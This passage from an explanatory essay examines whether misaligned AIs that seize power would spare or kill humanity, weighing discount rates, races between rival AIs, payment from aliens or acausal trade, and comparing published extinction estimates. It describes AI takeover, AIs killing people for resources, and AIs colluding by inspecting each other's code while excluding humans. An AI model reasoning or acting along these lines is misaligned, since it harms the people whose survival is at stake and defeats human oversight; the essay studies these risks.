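The condition *h* > *f* assumes that the AI acts on what it wants. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing very small priorities unrelated to their main work. Arranging something can take more effort than it is worth, so nobody does it. He considers it possible but unlikely that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep humans alive, know this, and never act on it. An AI reorganising a whole planet might find it easier to fit in minor projects than a busy person does.

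Levin doubts that a rogue AI would calculate how many galaxies it would lose by waiting. He says that when current AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona. He thinks some future AIs could fail in a similar way, turning on humanity even at great risk to themselves. Neither the length of the delay nor the number of galaxies lost would affect such an AI's decision.

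### Payment from elsewhere

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone made it worthwhile, but humans themselves would have little to offer. A common hope that it would trade with them anyway is based on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's finding that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Specialising and trading saves the more productive country one hour of work out of 26, and the other five out of 50.

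The law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries go on existing. It does not imply that a trading partner is worth more than the land it lives on. An AI could take the land and use it to make whatever people had been offering in trade.

The AI might find richer trading partners elsewhere. In the distant future, it could meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or for a record of them. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would do and act accordingly. If quantum physics implies that there are many parallel histories, people may have kept control of their AIs in some of them. Those people could decide to use part of their own universe for things that AIs like ours want, if those AIs spare the humans in their power. An AI that predicted this decision would have a reason to spare humans.

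A related idea is that the AI may be in a simulation run by someone who rewards AIs for sparing people. The AI could not easily rule this out.

If the AI gives a probability *p* to a payment worth a share *B* of everything it could reach, the condition for waiting becomes

*h* + *pB* > *f* + *r*

An AI that did not care about people would still accept a month's delay if it saw a 1 per cent chance of a reward worth at least 27 galaxies. The reward could come billions of years later, as long as the AI was patient.

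Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about human survival, but acknowledges that they may have better uses for their resources and that the AI would have to take bargains with them seriously. Habryka sees a circularity in the acausal version of this argument. People have something to bargain with only if they had a real chance of controlling a universe, so the rescue works best where alignment was not too hard. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds that aliens would need an unusually specific kind of kindness, because they would have to mind the loss of humans in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for.

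It is also unclear what the buyers would want, and the AI would have to decide before it knew who they were. Another commenter compares the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is a good bet. That argument is weaker if different gods might demand different things. Some buyers might want free humans with a star of their own, while others might want an untouched copy from the time of the takeover or a few specimens to study. If the AI stored brain scans, it could sell them to nearly any buyer and rebuild people later if someone asked.

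Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death. He suggests that buyers who cared about humans might pay specifically to prevent it. He agrees that his hopes for payment and for kindness are linked, because he would expect less of both aliens and AIs if humans turned out, on reflection, not to care about rescuing other humans.

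## When a short delay is expensive: impatience and competition

If a patient AI with no rivals delayed its expansion for a month, it would lose about 1.5 parts in 100 billion of what it could ever reach. An impatient AI, or one that had to share the solar system with a competitor, could lose millions of times more from the same delay. Greenblatt accepts in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that in either situation, an AI might kill people even if it cared about them slightly.

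### The arithmetic of impatience

Economists describe a preference for having things sooner with a discount rate. An AI that discounts at a yearly rate *ρ* values a resource that arrives in *t* years at e^(−*ρt*) of what it would be worth today. If a delay of *d* years pushes back everything the AI will ever get, the AI loses the share

1 − e^(−*ρd*)

For small losses, this is very close to *ρ* times *d*. If *ρ* is 1 per cent a year, the loss from a month's delay is about 0.08 per cent, more than 50 million times the loss from cosmic expansion.

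Much lower discount rates also matter. Greenblatt expects that caring slightly about humans would not stop an AI from killing them if a month's delay reduced the value of its resources by much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of 0.0012 per cent a year reduces their value by one part in a million each month. An AI with that rate would seem extraordinarily patient to us, since a resource would have to arrive 58,000 years late to lose half its value. For the AI to lose no more from discounting than from cosmic expansion, a resource would have to keep half its value after a delay of almost 4 billion years.

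An AI that would give up a billionth of everything for human survival would accept a delay of up to five and a half years if it did not discount the future at all. If it discounted the future at 0.0012 per cent a year, it would accept up to 44 minutes, and at 1 per cent a year, about three seconds. To accept a month's delay at 1 per cent, it would have to care about people more than 800,000 times as much.

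### What an impatient AI would want

Discounting also makes the AI favor nearby resources, because distant ones take so long to reach. The table assumes that probes travel at almost the speed of light and that there are about four stars per 1,000 cubic light-years, as there are near the Sun.

| Yearly discount rate | Loss from a month's delay | Time for value to halve | Where most of the value lies |
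|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012% | 1 part in a million | 58,000 years | The Milky Way |
| 1% | 0.08% | 69 years | Stars within a few hundred light-years |
| 10% | 0.8% | 7 years | Stars within a few dozen light-years |
| 50% | 4% | 17 months | The Sun and its planets |

Even a very low discount rate is enough to make other galaxies stop mattering to the AI. The Sun and its planets make up most of what it wants only if it discounts the future by around 50 per cent a year, or around 5 per cent if its probes travel at a tenth of light speed. An AI that impatient would lose a lot by leaving Earth intact, because Earth contains about half the rock and metal in the four inner planets. It could still take Earth apart and keep people in shelters elsewhere, if it were willing to wait while it moved them.

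An extremely impatient AI would not expand at all. If its industry could double every year, an AI with a discount rate above 69 per cent would rather have the output of one factory now than of two in a year. It would use what it had instead of building more. It might still take things that people needed, but it would have no reason to grow at the rapid pace that makes Earth lethal.

Greenblatt replies that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from seizing power, especially if much of the value is gone by the time it wins, and it has more reason to accept a deal that benefits it immediately.

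His reply is convincing for an AI that discounts the future faster than industry can grow, but weaker at lower rates. At 1 per cent a year, needing ten years for a takeover would reduce the prize's value to the AI by only about a tenth. Even at 50 per cent, an industry that doubled every year would grow faster than the AI discounted. The AI would capture the Sun's output after 45 years, and would value that prospect about 6,000 times as much as having all the energy humanity uses today. People could compete with this only by offering a share of future growth. An AI with a discount rate between roughly 0.001 per cent and a few tens of per cent a year could therefore want power badly and still be unwilling to wait a month.

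Greenblatt adds that several preferences other than impatience could have the same effect as a high discount rate. For example, an AI might fear losing everything before its probes had left. If it put that risk at 1 per cent a year, it would expect to lose 0.08 per cent by waiting a month, even though it wanted distant galaxies as much as a patient AI does. An AI might also want something done to Earth in particular. In his exchange with Soares, Christiano gives the example of an AI that cares about turning this planet into a giant data centre.

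### Pausing while a rival keeps growing

Competition makes delay expensive even for an AI that does not discount. Suppose two AIs each own half of the world's industry, and both double what they have every *T* days. One of them stops for *d* days to move people into shelters, while the other keeps building. The first AI then has 2^(−*d*/*T*) times as much industry as the second, and its share of the total is

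2^(−*d*/*T*) / (1 + 2^(−*d*/*T*))

If *T* is 16 and *d* is 30, it has 27% as much industry as its rival, and the even split has become about 21 to 79.

| Length of pause | Share left if industry doubles every year | Share left if industry doubles every 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 49.9% | 47.8% |
| 30 days | 48.6% | 21.4% |
| One year | 33.3% | About 1 part in 7 million |

The 16-day figure comes from Binder's work in *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* and covers only the energy supply, but a short delay causes large losses at either rate. At the slower rate, a two-day pause would lose the AI about 0.2 per cent of what it had, which is nearly 2 million times what an AI that gave humanity a billionth of its concern would give up.

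Avoiding a full stop would help only partly. An AI that diverted 1 per cent of its machines to build shelters, but otherwise kept expanding at the same pace, would end up with about half a per cent less than it would have had.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether such gaps last, using countries as its example. Two economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative sizes, so a split of 21 to 79 would persist. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the larger one pulls further ahead. But the smaller one can catch up by copying technologies that the leader had to invent. Forethought finds this the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others, and thinks a leader would need a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying.

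Rival AIs might find it harder to copy each other than rival countries do. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AIs do all the sensitive work, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the staff.

A lead could also disappear when growth reaches its limits, since the leader would stop growing while the other AI caught up. Forethought points out that the leader could prevent this by claiming the solar system's resources while still ahead. RAND, an American research institute, calls a lead that reinforces itself in this way a "decisive economic advantage". It models a contest between blocs of countries and describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" once the process takes hold.

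A delay could matter even more in a race to other galaxies. If both AIs sent equally fast probes to the same places, the one that launched a month late would reach every place a month after its rival. It might lose almost everything by pausing, unless the two had agreed on who would get what.

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He argues that moving a couple of days faster gains AIs as a group almost nothing in the long run, but can win one of them a much larger share. AIs fighting each other might also take resources that people needed, just to avoid losing.

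By the share formula, a two-day delay would change the share by only about two percentage points, even if industry doubled every 16 days. A couple of days would matter as much as Christiano suggests only if industry doubled within days or a slight lead decided the contest, as it might in a war. Soares does not expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI won quickly, no competitor would be left to gain ground while it waited.

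### Whether AIs could agree to pause

If both AIs pause for a month, they keep their equal shares and each loses only 1.5 parts in 100 billion. If each values human survival at a billionth of everything it could get, both would be better off pausing together than racing while everyone died, because human survival would be worth about 66 times as much to them as the pause lost them.

Yet each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Racing would raise its share from 50 to 79 per cent if its rival paused. If its rival raced, pausing would cut its share to 21 per cent and might not save anyone, since the rival's factories would still heat the planet. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each follow their own interest end up with a result that both like less than cooperation.

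Binder makes a similar argument about governments that might want to ban an automated economy. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing the robots, and any country that allowed them would be far richer within a few years. Binder concludes that "someone would say yes." He notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

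AIs would face the same temptation. If nine of ten equally large AIs paused for 30 days while the tenth kept doubling every 16 days, the tenth's share would rise from 10 to 29 per cent. But Binder describes a ban that must last indefinitely, in a world where almost any country could start building. The AIs would need to hold back for only about a month. There might be few of them, and together they would already control the factories.

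The AIs would still have to check that everyone had stopped. Large factories give off heat that satellites can detect, so a big expansion on Earth would be hard to hide. It would be harder to rule out small factories in space, or stockpiles of parts that would let a rival restart faster. Each AI would also have to worry that the other was using the month to design better machines.

Very little cheating would ruin the bargain for an AI that cared only slightly about human survival. At the 16-day rate, an AI that kept building for one extra hour would end up about 0.2 per cent larger, and its honest rival would lose about 0.09 per cent of what it had. If the honest AI valued human survival at a billionth, it would agree only if it thought the chance of being cheated was below about one in a million. It could accept a higher risk if the agreement forced a cheater to hand back its gains.

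AIs might reach that level of confidence by examining each other directly. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent agents could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code. In his example, someone asks one AI to check another's designs for tiny machines. The checker secretly wants as many paperclips as possible, and the designer wants staples. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. The checker verifies that the commitment is real and approves the design. Alternatively, the design could contain hidden code for a new superintelligence that would visibly divide the universe between the two AIs.

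AIs that could do this would not need to race. They could fix their final shares in advance, or build a joint successor that all of them had inspected, and a month's pause would again lose them only 1.5 parts in 100 billion. Nobody knows whether AIs produced by training could understand each other that well. Yudkowsky himself stresses that people have no idea what is going on inside today's models, and a more capable AI might find its rivals nearly as hard to understand.

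MIRI does not expect such bargains to include us. Yudkowsky thinks the natural outcome is for 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. People cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they could not verify its promises.

But people could benefit from an agreement they had no part in making. Suppose only one of the 20 AIs cares about humans, enough to give up a billionth of its own share for them, and the other 19 are indifferent. Each of the 20 would lose about 1.5 parts in 100 billion of its share from a month's pause. The caring AI could compensate all the others and cover its own loss with 3 parts in 10 billion of its share, less than a third of what it would be willing to give up. If all the shares are equal, it could do this for a group of up to about 66 AIs.

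But the other AIs might not accept fair compensation. An indifferent AI that knew how much the buyer cared about people could demand the buyer's entire budget, or threaten to keep building if it was refused. If none of the AIs cared about people, an agreement would only help them expand without fighting each other, and humans would die as they would under a single indifferent AI.

The AIs might have a selfish reason to be careful about whom they excluded. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule against leaving anyone behind. A weaker AI could therefore worry that abandoning humans would set a precedent for abandoning it next. Forethought sees several ways around the problem.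 One that would suit AIs especially well is for members of the first bloc to use AI technology to commit credibly to never splitting again. AIs that trusted such commitments could leave humans out without worrying about their own position.

### Deaths that nobody intended

Competition could also kill people without any AI seizing power. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, described earlier, a machine economy gradually covers the world's farmland with solar panels. They place it in the only one of their five categories in which nobody intends to kill. In the other four, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI does. They count a disaster as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people but ended up killing almost everyone.

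By that rule, deaths in a conflict between AIs could count as intentional or unintended. People who starved because two AIs were racing to build factories would be unintended victims. If an AI killed the people in one region to win, and this led to the deaths of nearly everyone else, all the deaths would count as intentional.

The robots in the farmland story listen patiently, and many people think of them as friends. When they join the workforce as legal persons, they pledge to donate their earnings to charity. Farming still disappears, because an owner who kept growing wheat would earn less and could buy fewer machines the following year. Many participants in such an economy could care slightly about people and still be unable to save them by acting alone.

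The story illustrates what could happen, and Critch and Tsimerman attach no probability to it. It depends on people losing nearly all their political power while the robots gain legal rights and, in some countries, elected office. It also depends on no government making the machine economy support the people it displaces. Growing everyone's food under lamps would use well under 1 per cent of a large machine economy's power. A small tax could cover that, but governments would have to impose it nearly everywhere at once, or production would move to places without it.

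### Aims too small to act on

A patient AI without rivals could also let people die through neglect, which Greenblatt considers possible but unlikely. He doubts it partly because developers select AIs so strongly for ability that most obvious kinds of irrationality should disappear. But a capable AI might still make a mistake or have only a limited capacity for pursuing small aims.

Taking time to think about the problem would not in itself lose an AI much. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its potential resources for humanity's sake could stop everything for years to consider what to do about humans, and still lose less than that.

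The AI could more easily go wrong by budgeting badly. Suppose it gave each minor aim a fixed share of its current resources, and the share for humans was a billionth. By the time waste heat was about to make much of Earth uninhabitable, the AI's industry would be using around 20,000 terawatts. A billionth of that is 20 megawatts, enough to grow food under lamps for about 2,000 people. To feed everyone, the AI would have to use 4 million times that share, in effect borrowing from the much larger resources it expected to have later. This would delay its growth by only a couple of hours if industry doubled every 16 days, or about two days if it doubled every year. An AI that compared the delay with its whole future would easily accept it, but one that kept each aim within its current budget would not.

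At the 16-day rate, it would also have to notice the mistake within about four months of first being able to power the farms. After that, it could bring people back only if it had already scanned their brains.

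## How likely this route to extinction is

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. Someone who thought a takeover was 20 per cent likely would therefore put the chance of extinction by this route at 3 per cent.

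### Rebuilding Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt starts with two guesses. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care a little or because someone else would reward them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive is not enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing each other or fail to act on minor aims. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore

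0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

or about 70 per cent.

He then allows for a 30 per cent chance that the AIs have a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources. AIs with a motive that strong would probably spare people even if they were impatient or had rivals, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15. If strong motives always worked, the figure would fall to 13, so his adjustment is reasonable. People are then spared in 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent, of takeovers, which leaves 28 per cent for mass death. He lowers this to 25 per cent because some AIs might not want to grow quickly.

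Greenblatt does not explain why he assigns 15 of those 25 points to extinction. The figure matches the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone, in which case he expects everyone to die. The other 10 points would then cover takeovers in which the AIs had some motive to spare people but saved only some of them.

He considers two further causes of extinction. AIs that want people dead, or want to alter them beyond recognition, add 4 per cent. The takeover itself adds 5 per cent in cases where growth does not kill everyone. If the three causes are independent, the total is

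1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) = 0.22

which he rounds up to about 25 per cent. Industrial growth accounts for roughly two-thirds of it.

In the 75 per cent of takeovers that humanity survives, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die. Including the extinctions, he therefore expects about half of all people to die on average (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51). The 35 per cent is consistent with his other figures, which imply that, where humanity survives, growth kills about 16 per cent of people on average, the takeover 21 per cent and hostile AIs perhaps 3 per cent. Together these would kill about 36 per cent.

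The arithmetic is therefore sound, but every input is a judgement. Nobody has data on how often AIs that seize power care about people, and one reader of the post complained that they never knew how seriously to take the percentages.

### Changing the two main guesses

Let *m* be the chance that the AIs have some motive to spare people, and *q* the chance that the motive is not enough. The chance of mass death from industrial growth is then

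1 − *m*(1 − *q*)

before the small reduction for AIs that do not want to grow quickly.

| Chance of some motive (*m*) | Mass death if *q* is 5% | Mass death if *q* is 15% | Mass death if *q* is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 19% | 43% |
| 85% | 19% | 28% | 49% |
| 50% | 53% | 58% | 70% |
| 15% | 86% | 87% | 91% |

Near Greenblatt's values, the two guesses matter equally. Lowering the probability of a motive by ten percentage points, or raising the probability that it fails (*q*) by ten, adds 8.5 points to the chance of mass death. If a motive is unlikely, *q* has little effect on that chance.

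One reader who accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent: 1 per cent for concern from training, 1 per cent for trade with humans in parallel histories, and 5 to 10 per cent for trade with aliens. With Greenblatt's 15 per cent for *q*, mass death is then about 90 per cent likely. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, could imagine lowering the chance that an AI cares a little to 50 per cent, but not to 10. At 50 per cent, mass death is slightly more likely than not.

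### Greenblatt's later numbers

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that growth would kill more than half of humanity, or do something equally bad to them, to about 35 per cent. He put "something which is effectively like extinction" at about 25 per cent, and said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction explained much of the change. If the 25 per cent refers to growth alone and his other figures stay the same, the chance of extinction from all causes rises from 22 to 32 per cent.

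He also gave separate odds for the two kinds of motive. He thought it 35 per cent likely that AIs would care enough about people to give up more than a ten-billionth of their resources for them, which would allow a delay of about 200 days. He thought it 75 per cent likely that trade would make giving up that much worthwhile, provided that the AIs take seriously the idea of bargaining with parties they cannot contact and that nobody else offers them more to do something different.

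If those conditions always held, and the two kinds of motive were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, almost the same as Greenblatt's original figure. If the conditions held half the time, it would be 59 per cent, and mass death would be about 50 per cent likely. His revised 35 per cent for mass death fits only if they hold about 85 per cent of the time. With no trade, the formula gives a 70 per cent chance of mass death. Greenblatt's optimism therefore depends more on payment from elsewhere than on the AI's kindness. The two motives are also linked, so both are more likely to be missing than if they were independent.

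A commenter who argued with him at length allows at most 25 per cent for kindness and 50 per cent for trade, and thinks both figures should be much lower. Even at those upper limits, mass death is at least 47 per cent likely.

Greenblatt had already changed his estimates before 2025. In a comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes extinction 33 per cent likely given a takeover. He later changed this to a 40 per cent chance that more than half of humanity would die and a 20 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent would. He has thought about the question for years, so changes this large suggest that a ten-point difference between two people's estimates means little.

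### Christiano's ranking

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of causing billions of deaths, though not necessarily extinction. He ranks conflict between AIs first among the causes. He also ranks killings by weaker AIs during a takeover, and AI preferences that conflict with human survival, including impatience, above an AI that "literally doesn't care at all" and kills people for resources.

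Christiano does not divide the 50 per cent among the four causes. If these were the only causes and never overlapped, the indifferent AI could account for at most a quarter of it, or 12.5 per cent. This is close to the 15 per cent that Greenblatt gives to AIs with no motive to spare people. The two figures differ partly because Greenblatt counts deaths from races and impatience under industrial growth, while Christiano counts them under conflict and other preferences.

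Greenblatt and some commenters also disagree about how deadly the takeover itself would be. Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by the argument that coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Commenters objected that an AI, unlike coup leaders, would not need a population to rule or customers to sell to. One commenter thought that an AI with enough working robots might start a nuclear war as the fastest way to win. Greenblatt guessed that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

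### Soares, Levin and newer estimates

In his reply to Christiano, Soares gave no percentage, but he called it "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. He does not count it as survival if the AI then builds an improved imitation of humanity. He also does not rule out with high confidence that people will end up in an alien zoo or on an asteroid converted into a computer.

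John Clark Levin expects an outcome near one of two extremes. He gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures do not assume a takeover; if one happens, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

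Levin does not show how he got the 89 per cent, but the figure follows if a takeover means any outcome in which more than 1 per cent of people die, and if the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average: (29 + 4) / 37 = 0.89. This calculation leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt includes. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points Levin gives to outcomes with fewer deaths, his figure would fall to 70 per cent.

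He expects few outcomes in between, for several reasons. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

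Some newer estimates come from replies to Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, which asks why people who care most about the distant future now worry more about dangers other than extinction, such as a few humans using AI to seize power. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the human species survives past 2100 is more than 50 per cent and perhaps 80 per cent or more. Disempowerment is broader than takeover, and he thinks people would feel fairly content with it in most cases. His estimate also concerns the species, which could survive even if billions of people died. Another participant replied that there are strong arguments that extinction is the most likely result.

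A third person, Linch, mostly agreed with MacAskill but found anything like Greenblatt's 35 per cent death rate implausible. Linch expected takeovers to kill either under 5 per cent of people or over 95 per cent. But Greenblatt's figure is an average. If a third of the takeovers that humanity survived killed 95 per cent of people and the rest killed 5 per cent, the average would be 35 per cent.

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of December 2025, asked for the chance of mass loss of life given AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Twelve people answered, and the median was 15 per cent. One respondent argued for a low figure on the grounds that sparing Earth from overheating would delay the AI by about a month and lose around a trillionth of the value. The loss is about 15 times larger by Ord's cosmology, but still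 tiny.

| Source | What the estimate assumes | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Billions of deaths | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Misaligned takeover | Extinction through industrial growth | 15% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Misaligned takeover | Extinction from all causes | About 25% |
| Greenblatt, revised | Misaligned takeover | More than half of people dead, or as badly off, through growth | About 35% |
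| Levin | No takeover assumed | Extinction, or a tiny remnant in a zoo | 29% |
| Levin | Takeover | Average share of people killed | About 89% |
| MacAskill | Human disempowerment | Species extinct by 2100 | Under 50%, perhaps 20% or less |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | AGI | Mass loss of life | 15% (median of 12) |

Only Greenblatt's figures separate industrial growth from other causes. The poll results and Levin's 29 per cent look much lower than some of the others partly because they include futures in which AIs never take over.

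### What counts as a death

Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI uploads them without their consent, unless they would accept it after thinking it over. He also counts people as dead if the AI stores their scans and never runs them.

The commenter who argued with him at length doubted that consent would be clear. An AI could arrange matters so that people had to choose between dying, living modestly in their bodies and living far better as uploads. Most might choose to be uploaded, even though most people, with their present beliefs, would consider the result closer to death than survival. The commenter suggested polling the public on this. Another commenter expected many religious people to prefer an ordinary death to being uploaded and traded to aliens.

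Greenblatt says that treating every upload without informed consent as a death would not change his numbers much, because he expects a kind AI to keep objectors physically alive. If he is wrong about that, the definition could matter more. Suppose AIs spare most people in 75 per cent of takeovers, but upload everyone against their will in a fifth of those cases. Counting those uploads as deaths would raise the chance of mass death in a takeover from 25 to 40 per cent.

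Soares uses a stricter standard for what counts as survival. He accepts that an AI might sell stored brain scans to aliens, but every future he finds plausible involves something he counts "pretty squarely" as death. He does not think he has to mention these exceptions when he warns people, because people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers.

Estimates of the risk of extinction also depend on the time limit. Greenblatt's 2025 definition of extinction is every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover, so it would include a case where the AI let everyone live out a normal life but allowed no more births. His earlier estimates did not count that as killing.

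### Whether the number matters

Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction, since humanity loses control of its future either way. MacAskill goes further and says that AI safety is about who guides the future, because AIs would spread to the stars in almost every scenario where they disempowered people. He thinks there is less than a 1 per cent chance that something happens by 2100 to prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and more than a 50 per cent chance that something meaningfully changes how good its future is.

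Soares agrees that the fate of the wider universe matters more, and says this is why he has not thought deeply about whether people would end up dead or in a zoo. Carl Shulman objects that most people care more about their own and their families' survival, and that they hear Yudkowsky say on podcasts that death is nearly certain. If that is false, he argues, it frightens people into supporting a cause they might otherwise care less about. He says climate activists, similarly, should not claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. He thinks people who make such a persuasive claim need to check it as carefully as they would an inconvenient one. Soares denies that he misled anyone, and suspects that people would find on reflection that they care about more than their own and their families' lives.

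The poll gives some support to Shulman's view of what people care about, though the sample is tiny and readers of that forum are unusual. About 80 per cent of the 21 people who answered a question on the meaning of "doom" did not count disempowerment by itself. For anyone who agrees with them, the chance of dying is most of what makes a takeover bad.

The number might still not change their main decision. The median respondent thought a 1 per cent chance of doom was enough to make developing AGI unacceptable, though at most seven people answered that question. If a takeover is 20 per cent likely, the chance of extinction is 2 per cent on the hopeful assumption and 18 per cent on the bleak one, both above that limit.

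The estimates matter more for choosing between kinds of work. Hutchinson notes that people who focus on extinction have more reason to work on misaligned AI than on human misuse of AI, because humans usually benefit from having other humans around. Greenblatt points out that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without preventing a takeover in the long run. These measures would save fewer lives if industrial growth later killed the same people.
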